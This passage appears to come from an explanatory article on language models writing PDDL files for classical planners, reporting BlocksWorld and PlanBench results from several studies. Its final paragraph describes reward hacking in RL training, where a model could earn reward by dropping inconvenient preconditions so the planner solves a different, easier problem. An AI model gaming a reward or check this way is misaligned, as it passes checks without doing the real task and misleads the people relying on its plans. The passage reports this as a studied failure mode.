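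This large advantage does not come from knowing the rules, because Jiang and colleagues supplied the domain file. The models wrote only the problem file, which lists the blocks, the starting atoms and the goal, so the task amounts to careful copying. The planner often failed on the largest problems, so the researchers did not always run it and counted an answer as correct if the problem file matched the true one exactly.

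Copying becomes harder when a short description stands for a huge problem. For example, a one-sentence description that puts all the even-numbered blocks among 10,000 in a single stack requires a problem file with thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues had the models write a short Python program that generates the file, and with this method the stronger models solved every problem in their new benchmark of such descriptions.

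Corrêa and colleagues report better results for their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 34 of 45 BlocksWorld problems with up to 477 blocks by planning directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro is larger than Gemini 3 Flash, and it received its problems in PDDL instead of English. The collapse at 30 blocks occurred with smaller models and this prompt, so it is not a limit for language models in general.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, had a model write the rules as well as the problem. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on tasks in plain English, with no human-written PDDL. The main reward was for writing files from which the planner Fast Downward could find a plan. On PlanBench's tasks, the trained model succeeded on 98% of BlocksWorld problems and 71% of Mystery BlocksWorld problems. Without this training, GPT-4o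 writing PDDL for a planner succeeded on 87% and 37%. PlanBench states its rules in the prompt, so the task is mainly translation, and the lower scores on Mystery BlocksWorld show that unfamiliar names make even translation harder.

A planner checks plans only against the rules it receives, so during training the model could earn the reward by omitting an inconvenient precondition, such as clear(y) for stack. Partly to discourage this, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model two more roles, judging its files and repairing them. The final model solved an average of 70.8% of problems across four domains, but only 66.3% with files that were faithful to the task. About one success in 16 was a plan for a different problem from the one in the prompt. Running each plan under the true rules would catch many of these cases, but someone must already have written those rules.
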